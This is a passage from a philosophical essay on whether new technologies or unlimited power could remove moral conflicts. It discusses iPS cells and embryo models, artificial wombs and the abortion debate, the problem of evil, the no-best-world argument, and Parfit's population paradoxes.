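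In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Kyoto found that adding four genes to mouse skin cells made them behave much like embryonic stem cells. In 2007 his team and a group in Wisconsin did the same with human cells. Biologists call the resulting cells induced pluripotent stem cells, or iPS cells. "Pluripotent" means able to become any type of cell in the body.

For growing tissue, iPS cells have largely sidestepped the dispute over using embryos. Martinez Arias, Rivron and colleagues (2026), in *Human stem cell-based embryo models*, report that several types of cell grown from pluripotent stem cells are now in clinical trials. Researchers can also make iPS cells from a patient with a genetic disease and study how the disease develops. This gave even scientists who had no objection to using embryos a reason to adopt iPS cells, so the cells are more attractive than Baum's general description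 would suggest.

They didn't satisfy everyone completely. Yamanaka had chosen the genes to test because they were important in embryonic stem cells, so the alternative grew out of the older field. Scientists also still use embryonic stem cells, and Japan revised its guidelines for them in 2026. (Baum wrote his first post to welcome an even simpler way of reprogramming cells, which a Japanese team had just announced in *Nature*. The journal retracted the work a few months later. A sidestep has to work as science before it can help anyone morally.)

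Cells that can become any tissue also can't replace embryos for studying embryos themselves. Martinez Arias and colleagues say that research on early human development and on improving IVF relies on embryos donated by fertility clinics. This research is much needed because infertility affects about 15 percent of couples, only about a third of fertilised eggs develop beyond the third week, and many heart defects begin around then.

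Twenty years after Yamanaka's discovery, the dispute about embryo research still matters a great deal in practice. Several countries ban research on human embryos. Many others have a 14-day rule, which forbids scientists to grow an embryo beyond 14 days or past the appearance of the primitive streak, a groove that marks the main axis of the body. For years the rule hardly restricted researchers because they could not keep embryos alive that long. Now they can grow human embryos to day 14, and some want the limit extended. A committee of the Dutch Health Council has recommended allowing supervised research beyond 14 days, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics in Britain is considering an extension.

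### When a substitute becomes too much like the original

Stem cells may offer another way around that dispute. Under the right conditions, they organise themselves into embryo models, structures that resemble parts or stages of an embryo. Scientists can make these models in large numbers. A blastoid resembles an embryo just before it implants in the womb. A gastruloid imitates some of what happens between about day 14 and day 21, when the layout of the body forms.

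*Balancing flexibility and ethical oversight* (Kamisato and Akutsu, 2026) explains that people expect embryo models to avoid ethical concerns because scientists can make them without destroying embryos. But the models are useful because they resemble embryos, and a close enough resemblance would bring the concerns back.

A simple score illustrates the problem. Suppose a model scores 0 if it is nothing like an embryo and 10 if nobody could tell them apart. A study needs a model that scores at least *u*, and any model that scores *m* or more has whatever moral status an embryo has. The study can avoid the dispute only if

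*u* < *m*.

Suppose *m* is 8. A test of whether a drug harms developing tissue might need a model that scores 4, which raises no problem. A study of how a whole embryo develops might need a model that scores 9, which is morally no better than using an embryo. *Human Stem Cell-Based Embryo Models in Implantation Research* notes that many models raise no question about moral status, but some researchers aim for a model indistinguishable from an embryo.

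A model can resemble an embryo in some ways but not others, which gives researchers some choice about what to build. A gastruloid lacks the tissues that would form the placenta and cannot become a complete embryo, yet it lets scientists study events that the 14-day rule prevents them from studying in embryos. Someone who values embryos because they can become babies may not object to it, but someone who values the organised human form might. People who disagree about embryos will often disagree about *m* for the same reasons, so the original dispute remains.

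Sakr (2026), in *When embryo-likeness has moral consequences*, argues that a model with the features that give an embryo its moral status has the same status, whatever it came from and whatever people call it. Only a model that lacks those features avoids the ethical problem. Christopher Gyngell and colleagues similarly deny that any intrinsic feature gives embryos a higher status than models. *On the moral (in)equivalence of human embryos and stem cell-derived embryo models* (2025) disputes this. Sakr's opponents point to the variety of models and to what embryos mean to people. Sakr answers that symbolic meaning may justify different regulations but cannot explain why one of two things with the same relevant features matters less.

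Sakr's conditional claim is hard to reject, but it leaves open which features are relevant and whether any existing embryo model has them. A Japanese government panel concluded that current human embryo models could not develop into babies even in a womb. The panel inferred this from experiments with mouse embryo models, since a direct test in humans would be unethical.

Regulators have responded with rules for the models themselves. The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) publishes the main international guidelines. ISSCR (2025) dropped the distinction between "integrated" and "non-integrated" models and brought all three-dimensional models under oversight. BioNews' *ISSCR requires expanded oversight of embryo models, bans ectogenesis* reports that this is consistent with a British code of practice. Japan's revised guidelines took effect on 1 April 2026.

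| | ISSCR, August 2025 | Japan, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Appropriate oversight for all three-dimensional models | An ethics committee reviews each project and the researchers notify the government |
| Time in culture | A defined endpoint, and never to the point of potential viability | The shortest period the research needs, with no fixed limit |
| Transfer to a human or animal womb | Forbidden | Forbidden |

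Japan's ethics committees must also ask whether a less complete model would do. They try to keep each study's score as close to *u* as possible. *A two-tier framework for responsible research on human embryo models (2026)* calls for clear rules early on to avoid restrictions that could hold the field back for decades.

The people whose cells become models may have claims too. Someone who gave a skin sample for diabetes research may never have imagined that a laboratory would use it to make something like an embryo. Japan's guidelines do not always require a donor's specific consent when scientists use existing stocks of cells that did not come from embryos, and in some cases a chance to opt out is enough.

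Pluripotent stem cells could also become eggs or sperm. In 2016 Japanese researchers reported producing mouse pups from eggs grown from reprogrammed tail cells. If the technique works safely in humans, it could help infertile people have genetic children. But the only full test of a laboratory-grown human egg is to fertilise it, which creates an embryo. A method that began as a way to spare embryos could therefore lead scientists to create many more of them. The technique could also make someone a parent from a few skin cells, perhaps without her knowledge.

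ISSCR's 2025 guidelines keep its 2021 rules on such eggs and sperm, while Japan covers these cells and embryo models in the same document. *When is stem cell-related research ethical?* (Sugarman, 2026) lists both fields among those that may need special guidance and may even face restrictions or bans.

Whether iPS cells have relocated the conflict depends on what we owe embryos. If a five-day-old embryo has the same right to life as a child, mass-producing anything with the same moral status would be at least as bad as the research that iPS cells replaced, but the remaining problems are not tragic if embryos deserve only a little respect. Using iPS cells was meant to make it unnecessary to settle that question, and for growing replacement tissue it mostly has.

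### Lambs in bags

In April 2017 a team at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia announced that it had kept premature lambs alive in an artificial womb for up to four weeks. Scientific American's *Artificial Womb Trials in Humans Could Start Soon* reports that the experiment involved eight lambs. Vence's *Artificial Womb Supports Premature Fetal Lamb Development* compares their development to that of human babies born at about 23 weeks, roughly 17 weeks early.

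In the device described in *Artificial Womb Technology and Abortion* (Chatzikonstantinou and Cavolo, 2025), the lamb floats in artificial amniotic fluid, and its own heart pumps its blood through an external machine that adds oxygen. This lets its lungs keep developing instead of having to breathe air too soon. The team has said that the device cannot support a pregnancy from conception to birth and is not meant to.

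Human trials have taken longer than early headlines suggested. The Philadelphia team asked for permission to begin one, and in September 2023 the US regulator convened advisers to discuss what evidence and ethical safeguards a first trial would need (FDA, 2023). Fetalife, a Barcelona project, has since reported that animals survived 21 days in its artificial placenta and 13 months after birth with good brain development (Europa Press, *Desarrollan una placenta artificial donde los fetos prematuros pueden sobrevivir 21 días*, 2026).

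Forecasts differ widely. In September 2026 the Barcelona doctors expected a first human test in two or three years, according to Onda Cero's *Así funciona la placenta artificial que busca evitar secuelas en prematuros extremos* (2026). In November, El Español's *La incubadora líquida que reproduce las funciones del útero materno para neonatos* (2026) reported that Fetalife was finishing preparations for a trial with babies of 22 to 26 weeks. An Australian team still working with sheep thinks clinical use is at least 10 to 15 years away, according to Xinhua's *Researchers working on artificial placentas for premature babies* (2026).

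An artificial womb could dissolve a tragic conflict in a wanted pregnancy. Suppose a woman develops a dangerous illness at 23 weeks. If she stays pregnant, she may die, and if doctors deliver the baby, it may die or suffer lasting damage. The device could let both of them live and stay healthy, which is what she and her doctors wanted.

### Could artificial wombs end the dispute about abortion?

In *The Reproduction Revolution* (1984), Peter Singer and Deane Wells suggested that artificial wombs could reconcile the two sides of the abortion debate. Opponents of abortion want the fetus to live, and supporters of abortion rights want women to control their own bodies. If doctors could move a fetus to an artificial womb early in pregnancy, the woman would no longer be pregnant, the fetus would survive, and someone else could adopt the child.

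This proposal builds on a common defence of abortion. In 1971 the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson asked readers to imagine waking up connected to a famous violinist who needs to use their kidneys for nine months. She argued that they may disconnect themselves even though he will die, but that they have no right to make sure he dies if he survives. On this view, a woman has a right to stop being pregnant, and the death of the fetus is only an unavoidable result.

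Stratman (2020), in *Ectogestation and the Problem of Abortion*, uses Thomson's example to argue that the moral status of the fetus would no longer make much difference:

1. Either the fetus is a person or it is not.
2. If it is a person and doctors can transfer it safely, then in most cases the woman has a right to end her pregnancy but not a right to the fetus's death.
3. If it is not a person, the same is true.
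4. So a right to end a pregnancy does not include a right to the fetus's death.

Thomson's violinist example supports the second line. For the third, Stratman borrows an argument from Mary Anne Warren, who denied that newborns are persons but thought killing them was usually wrong because other people would be glad to raise them. Stratman adds an example in which Smith wants to put down a healthy dog, although his neighbour Jones offers it a good home. Even if dogs are not persons, it seems wrong for Smith to refuse the offer.

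Stratman assumes that transfer is cheap, widely available and no riskier for the woman than abortion is now, and that competent adults want the child. Stratman also allows for exceptions, such as pregnancies that result from rape.

The dog example is less convincing than it looks. A dog can enjoy the life that Jones offers, and killing it takes that life away. An early fetus has never been conscious, so it is not clear that it loses anything in the same way. Without that loss, the case for keeping it alive depends heavily on what the adopters want. But most people don't think a childless couple can demand another couple's leftover frozen IVF embryos. Stratman admits that the couple who provided the eggs and sperm arguably has the right to destroy such embryos, and says that a defender of the argument could deny this, though the denial would seem counterintuitive.

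### Not wanting to be a parent

In *Will artificial wombs end the debate over abortion rights?*, Greasley (2017) thinks the hope that artificial wombs could reconcile the two sides rests on a mistake about what women want. Bodily control is the most familiar argument for abortion rights, and artificial wombs would undermine it. But many women who have abortions mainly want to avoid becoming mothers or having a child raised by strangers. Transferring the fetus to an artificial womb would end the pregnancy but still result in a child they did not want to exist.

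In interviews that Leslie Cannold published in 1995, women rejected artificial wombs as a solution to an unwanted pregnancy whether or not they approved of abortion, even when Cannold described the procedure as no riskier or less convenient than abortion. Some said they would still feel responsible for the child. The interviews took place long before the Philadelphia experiment, so the women were not changing their reasons because a working device had weakened their case. But Cannold's study was too small to show how common these feelings are.

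Having a reason to avoid parenthood is not the same as having a right to the fetus's death. Stratman considers several ways to defend such a right and rejects them all:

- *Property.* The genetic parents might own the fetus. Stratman replies that owners may not always destroy what they own. Someone who bought a historic house could not simply demolish it if a preservation society offered to look after it. Stratman also doubts that parents own a fetus any more than they own a baby.
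- *Avoiding parenthood.* Parents who give up a child for adoption may also feel a lasting obligation, and so may people who donate eggs or sperm. Nobody thinks this gives them a right to prevent the feeling at any cost.
- *Genetic privacy.* A child would carry each parent's genes without their consent. But a person who discovers an unknown identical twin has no right against the twin's existence, although the twin shares all her genes.
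- *A joint right.* Joona Räsänen argued that the two parents could hold a right together, as two people can marry only if both agree. Stratman answers that this shows how they would have to use the right if they had it, and not that they have it.

The comparison with adoption leaves out a difference in consent. Donors choose to help create a child, and women who give up a baby usually choose adoption over raising it. A woman legally forced to accept transfer has made neither choice.

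However, men can already become genetic fathers against their will. A man cannot insist that a woman have an abortion, because her claim to control her body is stronger than his wish not to have a child. A weightier claim can therefore override the wish to avoid genetic parenthood, and whether a fetus in an artificial womb has such a claim depends on its moral status. Greasley likewise argues that control over parenthood is reason enough to end a fetus's life if doing so is not very different from contraception, but not if the fetus matters as much as a five-year-old. Artificial wombs were supposed to make the question of moral status unimportant, but the dispute still depends on it.

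### Transfer is something doctors do to a woman

Chatzikonstantinou and Cavolo say that moving a fetus into one of the artificial wombs now in development would require something like a caesarean section at about 22 weeks. Many women end early pregnancies with pills. Rodger (2020), in *Why Ectogestation Is Unlikely to Transform the Abortion Debate*, notes that in most high-income countries at least 90 percent of abortions take place before the 13th week. Transfer would therefore require most women seeking abortions in these countries to stay pregnant for at least another nine weeks and then have major surgery.

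The philosopher Christine Overall compares taking a living fetus from a woman without her consent to "deliberately stealing a body part". Stratman replies that nobody would force her, since she could refuse the transfer and stay pregnant. But if the law also banned abortion, her only choices would be surgery and pregnancy, and she would have little of the bodily freedom that the proposal promised.

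Better technology could weaken this objection. If doctors could one day move an eight-week-old fetus as easily as they now perform an abortion, transfer would be no harder on the woman's body than abortion. She might still object to doctors choosing the procedure for her. Some philosophers think that even a fetus with a right to life has no right to have surgeons open another person's body for its sake.

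In some countries, artificial wombs could create a legal problem even for women who never use one. Britain and the Netherlands link their time limits for abortion to viability, the stage at which a fetus can survive outside the woman's body. If a device meant for premature babies could save younger fetuses, legislators might lower the limit. That would shift the conflict to women who could not afford to have the fetus transferred, or could not get a transfer in time. They would have to continue their pregnancies because other women's fetuses could survive.

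Chatzikonstantinou and Cavolo reviewed 48 papers and found 12 in favour of replacing abortion with transfer to an artificial womb and 28 against. Most opponents thought requiring transfer would violate women's rights, though many would welcome transfer as an extra choice. Several philosophers have changed their minds. Stratman now supports access to abortion whether or not artificial wombs exist, and William Simkulet has moved in the same direction. Räsänen has moved towards a compromise that would require transfer once it is possible.

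### A dispute about the being in the machine

Rodger agrees with Stratman's earlier view that there is no right to the fetus's death, but doubts that artificial wombs would change much. Women with unwanted pregnancies can already give up a baby for adoption, and few do. In one American study, women who had abortions said that giving up their child would be morally unconscionable. Women who reject adoption are unlikely to choose surgery to move the fetus to an artificial womb, followed by adoption. Rodger concludes that few would do so unless the law restricted abortion.

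If many did, the dispute would shift to the being in the artificial womb, which the legal scholar Elizabeth Chloe Romanis calls a "gestateling". Rodger and colleagues call killing it "gestaticide". Imagine that doctors discover a severe brain abnormality after a transfer, and the adopters withdraw. The genetic parents want the machine switched off, but a nurse thinks that would be murder. Nobody is pregnant any more, so neither side can appeal to a woman's control over her body. They have to argue about whether the gestateling has a right to life.

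Singer denies that even a newborn baby is a person with the same right to life as an adult, because it lacks self-awareness and rationality. Opponents of abortion who welcomed his proposal for artificial wombs would still disagree with him about whether it is seriously wrong to turn one off.

Rodger also points out that the Philadelphia device was transparent. If families could watch a fetus grow, people might come to see it as a baby and judge abortion more harshly. This could put pressure on women even if transfer were voluntary. A woman might have to explain why she did not choose the artificial womb, much as Velleman's patient has to justify staying alive.

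### Finding out what each side wants

Whether an invention can sidestep a dispute depends on what people on each side would accept in place of what they have now:

| Invention | One side wants | The other side wants | Does it provide both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine that returns lost blood | The child to survive | No blood from other people | Yes, if the child's own blood is enough |
| iPS cells for growing tissue | Cells that can become any tissue | No destroyed embryos | Largely |
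| iPS cells for studying development | Knowledge of how embryos grow | No destroyed embryos or their moral equals | Only where a limited model is enough |
| Artificial womb in place of abortion | No pregnancy, no forced surgery and often no child | The fetus to live | No, if the woman does not want a child to exist |

Stem cell researchers who wanted replacement tissue had no interest in destroying embryos, so they lost little when they could get suitable cells elsewhere. The proposal for artificial wombs is based on the assumption that women who want abortions would likewise gladly avoid the death of the fetus. This is true of some women, but others want no child of theirs to be born. Artificial wombs could end the conflict over pregnancy, but no improvement in the technology could give these women what they want while keeping the fetus alive, so their conflict with people who want it to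 live would remain.

Abortion opponents' claim is also easy to misdescribe as concern only for the fetus's survival. Chatzikonstantinou and Cavolo cite opponents who reject transfer even if the fetus would survive, because they think it is wrong to deliberately separate a healthy fetus from its mother.

Without an artificial womb, nobody can end an early pregnancy and keep the fetus alive, so a woman has little reason to say whether she wants the pregnancy to end, the fetus to die, or both. The slogan "My body, my choice" covers both outcomes. An engineer who treats it as a complete list of requirements will build the wrong thing. Cannold described the invention to the people it was meant to help and asked whether they would use it.

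## What unlimited power could not remove

Even an all-powerful being could not satisfy both a pregnant woman who wants no child of hers to be born and the people who want her fetus to live. Philosophers of religion have long discussed what such a being could do and what it would owe to others, usually to find out whether God exists. Their arguments also bear on the dissolution thesis, because the strongest form of that thesis is false if an agent with unlimited power and knowledge would still face grave conflicts.

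The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omnipotence* defends the view of Thomas Aquinas and Maimonides that even an all-powerful agent could not bring about something impossible, such as a cube without a shape. Descartes seems to have disagreed. No agent could change the past either. If the lifeguard became all-powerful the day after a swimmer drowned, she could presumably bring him back to life, but she could not make it true that his family had never grieved. *Omnipotence* also argues that there could not be two all-powerful agents, since one might try to move a feather while the other tried to keep it still. So giving both Antigone and Creon unlimited power could not settle their dispute.

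### Creating free people without the possibility of evil

Naraghi (2022), in *God, Tragic Dilemmas, and the Problem of Gratuitous Evil*, accepts that an all-powerful, all-knowing God would escape most of the conflicts people face. In his example, someone who has promised to meet a friend at four o'clock comes across an accident victim whom nobody else can save. With better foresight, this person would have chosen another time, and with enough speed, they could save the victim and still be punctual. God has no such limits, so he could avoid or dissolve conflicts of this kind. But more power won't help if meeting one obligation logically rules out meeting another.

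Naraghi's main example is the creation of the world:

1. Other things being equal, a world with free creatures is better than one without them. So a perfectly good God ought to create free creatures.
2. Other things being equal, a world where evil is impossible is better than one where it is possible. So God ought to create a world where evil is impossible.
3. Free creatures are able to choose evil, so a world that contains them also contains the possibility of evil.
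4. Therefore God cannot do both of the things he ought to do.

The third line depends on a libertarian account of free will, on which a choice is free only if nothing determines it beforehand. On that account, God could not make people free and also guarantee that they would never choose evil. Compatibilists think someone can act freely even if earlier causes determined what she would want and do. If they are right, God could create free people whose characters always led them to choose well, and the conflict would dissolve.

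Knowledge might help even if the libertarian account is true. Some philosophers think there are facts about what a person would freely do in any situation, such as whether Jessica would accept a grant if offered one. A creator who knew all these facts could look for people and situations that would never lead to evil, although there might not be any. Other philosophers deny that there are such facts, because nothing about the offer makes Jessica decide one way or the other.

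The second line also concerns only the possibility of evil. If God created free people and none of them ever did wrong, nobody would have suffered from their freedom. Creating them is therefore more like taking a grave risk than doing a grave wrong, and an all-powerful creator could limit the risk. It could let people choose between kindness and rudeness, for example, but make them unable to kill each other. Someone who values the freedom to make serious moral choices might reply that this would remove most of what makes freedom worth having. The conflict is necessary only if both that reply and the libertarian account are right.

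Naraghi's second example does not involve free will. In it, some great good, such as the evolution of human beings, depends on animals that can feel, and the laws of nature require that such animals also be able to suffer. God then has to give up the good or allow the suffering. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, an all-powerful agent could overrule any law of nature. This conflict therefore looks contingent, unless the good could not exist under different laws.

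Some necessary conflicts are easy to avoid. An all-knowing agent would never have promised each of two families that it would reach their relative first. Naraghi also mentions Abraham, whom God commands to sacrifice his son. Abraham cannot both obey God and protect the boy, but God can end the conflict by withdrawing the command, as he does in the Bible. The only conflicts an all-powerful agent could not escape are those between duties it would have had no matter what it had done before. Naraghi's creation example may be one of these.

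### Could a perfect agent's duties conflict?

Immanuel Kant thought that a person's duties could not conflict. He argued that a duty makes an action necessary and that two opposed actions cannot both be necessary, so if one of them is a duty, the other is not.

Naraghi avoids this objection by using "ought" in a weaker sense. When he says that God ought to create free creatures, he means only that one moral value counts in favor of it, while another counts in favor of a world where evil is impossible. If neither option is better, God's only strict duty is to choose one of them. Naraghi calls this a tragic dilemma, but it is a tragic tradeoff rather than a moral dilemma in the strict sense, because God violates no duty whichever he chooses.

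That is enough for Naraghi's purpose, which is to answer people who say that a good God would not allow pointless evils. He replies that any terrible event might have had an equally terrible alternative, and that even God might have been unable to prevent both. This is hard to rule out, but also hard to believe about a particular event, such as a child's death from malaria, unless someone can say what the alternative was. Naraghi presents the possibility as a reason for doubt and does not claim to know why evil exists.

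On a more traditional view, everything a perfect agent allows is justified. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if God exists and this is a best possible world, every evil in it must be necessary for some greater good. God's choice in every conflict would then be justified, but that might not dissolve every conflict. Anyone who thinks Iphigenia could complain of dying for other people's benefit should take that complaint just as seriously from someone God allows to suffer for others.

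God might also have fewer duties than Naraghi assumes. Murphy argues in *Divine Rationality, Divine Morality, and Divine Love* that an absolutely perfect being would never intend evil, but would be free to promote its creatures' well-being or not. God would then have no duty to create a better world, and the conflict would never arise, but the creatures would suffer just as much. Murphy's view also doesn't remove the conflict for a very powerful human being, who would still have a duty to help others, just as a lifeguard with a boat is not free to ignore the people drowning in front of her.

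### Jephthah's vow

A God who never faced a dilemma might still let people face them. In the Book of Judges, Jephthah vows that if God gives him victory over the Ammonites, he will sacrifice whoever first comes out of his house when he returns. He wins, and his daughter is the first to come out. Some readers think he only condemned her to lifelong virginity. Robinson (2004), in *The Story of Jephthah and his Daughter*, finds too little support for this reading in the text and concludes that Jephthah probably killed her.

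Mann's *Jephthah's Plight* discusses two religious views of moral dilemmas. The first is that a God who cares for his creatures would never put one of them in a situation where she could not avoid doing wrong. The second is that this happens only to people who have already freely done wrong. Jephthah, whose vow was reckless, seems to fit the second view, which many scholars attribute to Aquinas. Mann argues that these scholars are mistaken, partly because of what Aquinas wrote about Jephthah. He thinks believers can accept real dilemmas and still believe in a caring God, but that they should seriously consider abandoning the principle that "ought" implies "can".

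Blaming Jephthah does not explain why God would let his daughter die, since she had made no vow. God could also have avoided the conflict by sending a goat out of the house first or by releasing Jephthah from his vow. Jephthah would still have been free to make the vow. A believer might answer that people's choices would not be serious if God always prevented the consequences. But God could prevent only the worst ones. Marcus's principle of preventing moral conflicts seems to apply especially to someone who can arrange everything.

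### When there is always a better option

Unlimited power can also create a difficulty by leaving a creator with no best option. Suppose option *n* is to make a world of *n* billion happy people. If the creator can make at most ten billion people, option 10 is best. If there is no limit, option *n* + 1 is always better than option *n*, so whatever the creator does, someone can ask why it did not do better.

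Aquinas believed that God could always have made a better world. Rowe (2002), in *Can God be Free?*, argues that if this is true, there is no perfectly good creator:

1. For every world that an all-powerful, all-knowing being could create, there is a better one it could create.
2. If an all-knowing being creates a world when it could have created a better one, there could be a being morally better than it.
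3. There could not be a being morally better than a perfectly good one.
4. Therefore no all-powerful, all-knowing being that creates a world is perfectly good.

Norman Kretzmann objected that if there is no best world, creating one is logically impossible, and failing to do the impossible is not a fault. Rowe agrees, but says the creator has also failed to do something possible, because if it chose option 10, it could have chosen option 11.

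Daniel and Frances Howard-Snyder argue against the second line with a story about several gods. Jove is willing to create any good world and uses a randomising device, which picks world 777. Juno does the same and gets world 999. Her world is better than Jove's, but only by luck, so she is not morally better than he is. Rowe accepts this but retells the story of a third god, Thor, who refuses to consider worlds 1 to 800 while better ones are available, and who creates world 888. Thor seems better than Jove because his standard is higher. But another god could have a higher standard than Thor, and so on without end, so none of them would be perfectly good.

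Leftow (2005), in *No best world*, argues that creatures' free will is enough to block Rowe's argument. If creatures have libertarian free will, how good a world turns out to be depends partly on their choices, and the creator may be unlucky.

van Inwagen (2024), in *Improvable Creations*, replies that a person's goodness depends on what she is like and not on whether her list of options has an end. He imagines a perfect mother, Susan, whom the Devil tells to pick any probability greater than zero. That number will be the chance that her son comes to a bad end. Whatever she picks, she could have picked a smaller number, but it would be absurd to conclude that she is not a perfect mother.

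This seems absurd partly because Susan can make the danger as small as she likes. If she picks one in a trillion, choosing any smaller number could reduce her son's risk by at most another one in a trillion. In a second version, the Devil has secretly multiplied the danger by a huge number and lets Susan divide it by any number she names. The danger is a probability, so it cannot have been greater than 1, and dividing it by a trillion leaves at most one in a trillion. A creator of happy people cannot get close to a limit like this, because if it creates ten trillion people, it could have created a hundred trillion or any larger number.

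Killoren (2012), in *Moral Intuitions, Moral Perceptions, and Moral Dilemmas*, concludes that a creator with unlimited power cannot avoid doing wrong. For any world it might create, it has a very strong moral reason to create a better one, since trillions of happy lives may be at stake, and no reason not to. Killoren thinks this gives the creator an absolute obligation, for each world, to create a better one. It therefore has infinitely many obligations and will violate infinitely many of them.

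Killoren calls this a moral knot. It differs from the lifeguard's situation because any two of the obligations are compatible. A creator who ought to do better than option 5 and better than option 9 can choose option 10. The creator can meet any finite number of these obligations at once, but not all of them. If every option is therefore wrong, the creator faces what Vallentyne calls a prohibition dilemma (*Two types of moral dilemmas*, 1989). Vallentyne argues that showing prohibition dilemmas to be impossible is much harder than showing that obligations can't conflict.

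### Is a good enough choice permissible?

Many philosophers reply that an agent cannot be morally required to choose the best option when there is no best option. In such cases, Vallentyne writes, an agent can be required only to come close to the maximum or to do enough. Bruce Langtry gives the example of a powerful being who offers to extend your life by any finite number of good days you name. Naming no number would be foolish, so you should choose one that is good enough.

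Kraay (2013), in *Can God Satisfice?*, doubts that a perfect God can be defended by appeal to "satisficing", or settling for a good enough option. Herbert Simon introduced the idea because people often lack the information and computing ability to find the best option, and God lacks neither. Philosophers also disagree about whether it is ever reasonable to knowingly choose an option when a better one is available. Roy Sorensen considers a wine that improves every day forever and concludes that it would not be rational to drink it on any day. Kraay adds that even if a choice is permissible, someone else might do more than morality requires, so showing that God did nothing wrong would not show that nobody could be better.

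That last objection is a problem for theology, but an agent can avoid tragic choices without being unsurpassable, as long as it has an option that leaves no serious claim unmet. The creator of happy people seems to have many such options, since it could give everyone it creates a long and wonderful life. As Kraay explains, Robert Adams argued that God would not wrong the people in a less excellent world by creating it if they would not have existed in the best world, had lives worth living, and could not have been happier in any other world. An all-powerful creator might always be able to make people happier, so the third condition may be impossible to meet. But someone with a wonderful life has little reason to complain that it could have been better.

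The problem is more serious if every option includes suffering. Van Inwagen has argued elsewhere that God may need to allow some evil for his purposes even though there is no smallest amount that would be enough. Whatever amount he allowed, someone would suffer more than was necessary. If the excess is extra time in pain, God could make it as short as he liked, much as Susan can reduce the danger to her son. The suffering that remained would be tragic, but it would come from a purpose that God could not achieve without evil. The lack of a best option could make matters worse only if there were already a necessary conflict like the one Naraghi describes.

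### Principles that disagree about who should exist

The creator's worlds were at least easy to rank. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described a choice in which plausible judgments about populations contradict each other. He called it the mere addition paradox. The numbers below are made-up levels of wellbeing, and any life above zero is worth living:

| Population | First hundred people | Second hundred people |
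|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | Never exist |
| A+ | 100 | 40 |
| B | 80 | 80 |

Many people find these three judgments plausible:

1. A+ is not worse than A, because it only adds people whose lives are worth living, and nobody else loses anything.
2. B is better than A+, because it contains more wellbeing in total (16,000 instead of 14,000) and everyone has an equal share.
3. A is better than B, because a larger population does not make up for everyone having a worse life.

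But if A is better than B and B is better than A+, then A must be better than A+, which contradicts the first judgment. Someone could give up the third judgment and accept that B is at least as good as A. But repeating the same steps, adding more people and then sharing wellbeing equally, leads to an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. That population would also have to be at least as good as A. Parfit called a result of this kind the Repugnant Conclusion.

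The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several theorems showing that the problem does not depend on Parfit's particular example. Each theorem takes a few conditions that seem hard to deny and proves that no consistent ranking of populations can meet them all. One set of conditions is roughly as follows:

- If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first has an equally good life that is better than any life in the second, the first population is better.
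- Large gains for enough people can make up for a tiny loss to one person.
- A slight loss to one well-off person can be worthwhile if it raises enough worse-off people to her new level.
- Some number of miserable lives is bad enough that adding them is no better than adding any number of lives worth living.
- Adding some group of people with wonderful lives is at least as good as adding certain terrible lives together with any number of lives barely worth living.

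The conflict among Arrhenius's conditions is logical, so even unlimited power could not remove it. Williams distinguishes conflicting beliefs from conflicting obligations, and whether knowledge would help depends on which kind of conflict this is. If the conditions are beliefs about which populations are better, at least one is false, and an all-knowing agent would know which. But if each condition is a separate demand on whoever chooses, an agent could know everything and still have to leave one of them unmet.

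This puzzle becomes a practical decision for anyone who can determine who will exist, such as a government that is settling a new planet and can choose only between A, A+ and B. The government could choose A without contradicting any of the three judgments, since none implies that another option is better. But suppose the extra people in A+ would do useful work that raised the first hundred people from 100 to 101. A+ would then seem better than A, since everyone in A would gain and the extra people would have good lives. B would still seem better than A+, and A better than B. Whatever the government chose, another option would seem better, as in Sen's example of Lewd and Prude.

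These choices may not be tragic. If the government chooses A, the second hundred people never exist, so none of them has an unmet claim. If it chooses A+, they do exist and can ask for a fairer share. Meeting that request in full would put everyone at 80 and take 21 points from each of the first hundred. If a life at 40 includes frequent hunger and the first hundred need what they have for medical care, the government has created a serious conflict by bringing the second hundred into existence.

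An all-powerful agent could avoid that conflict by giving all two hundred people lives at 101. It would still face the endless series of better worlds, but it could meet every serious claim of the people it created. The conflict is much harder for an agent that can decide how many people will exist but cannot give them all good lives.
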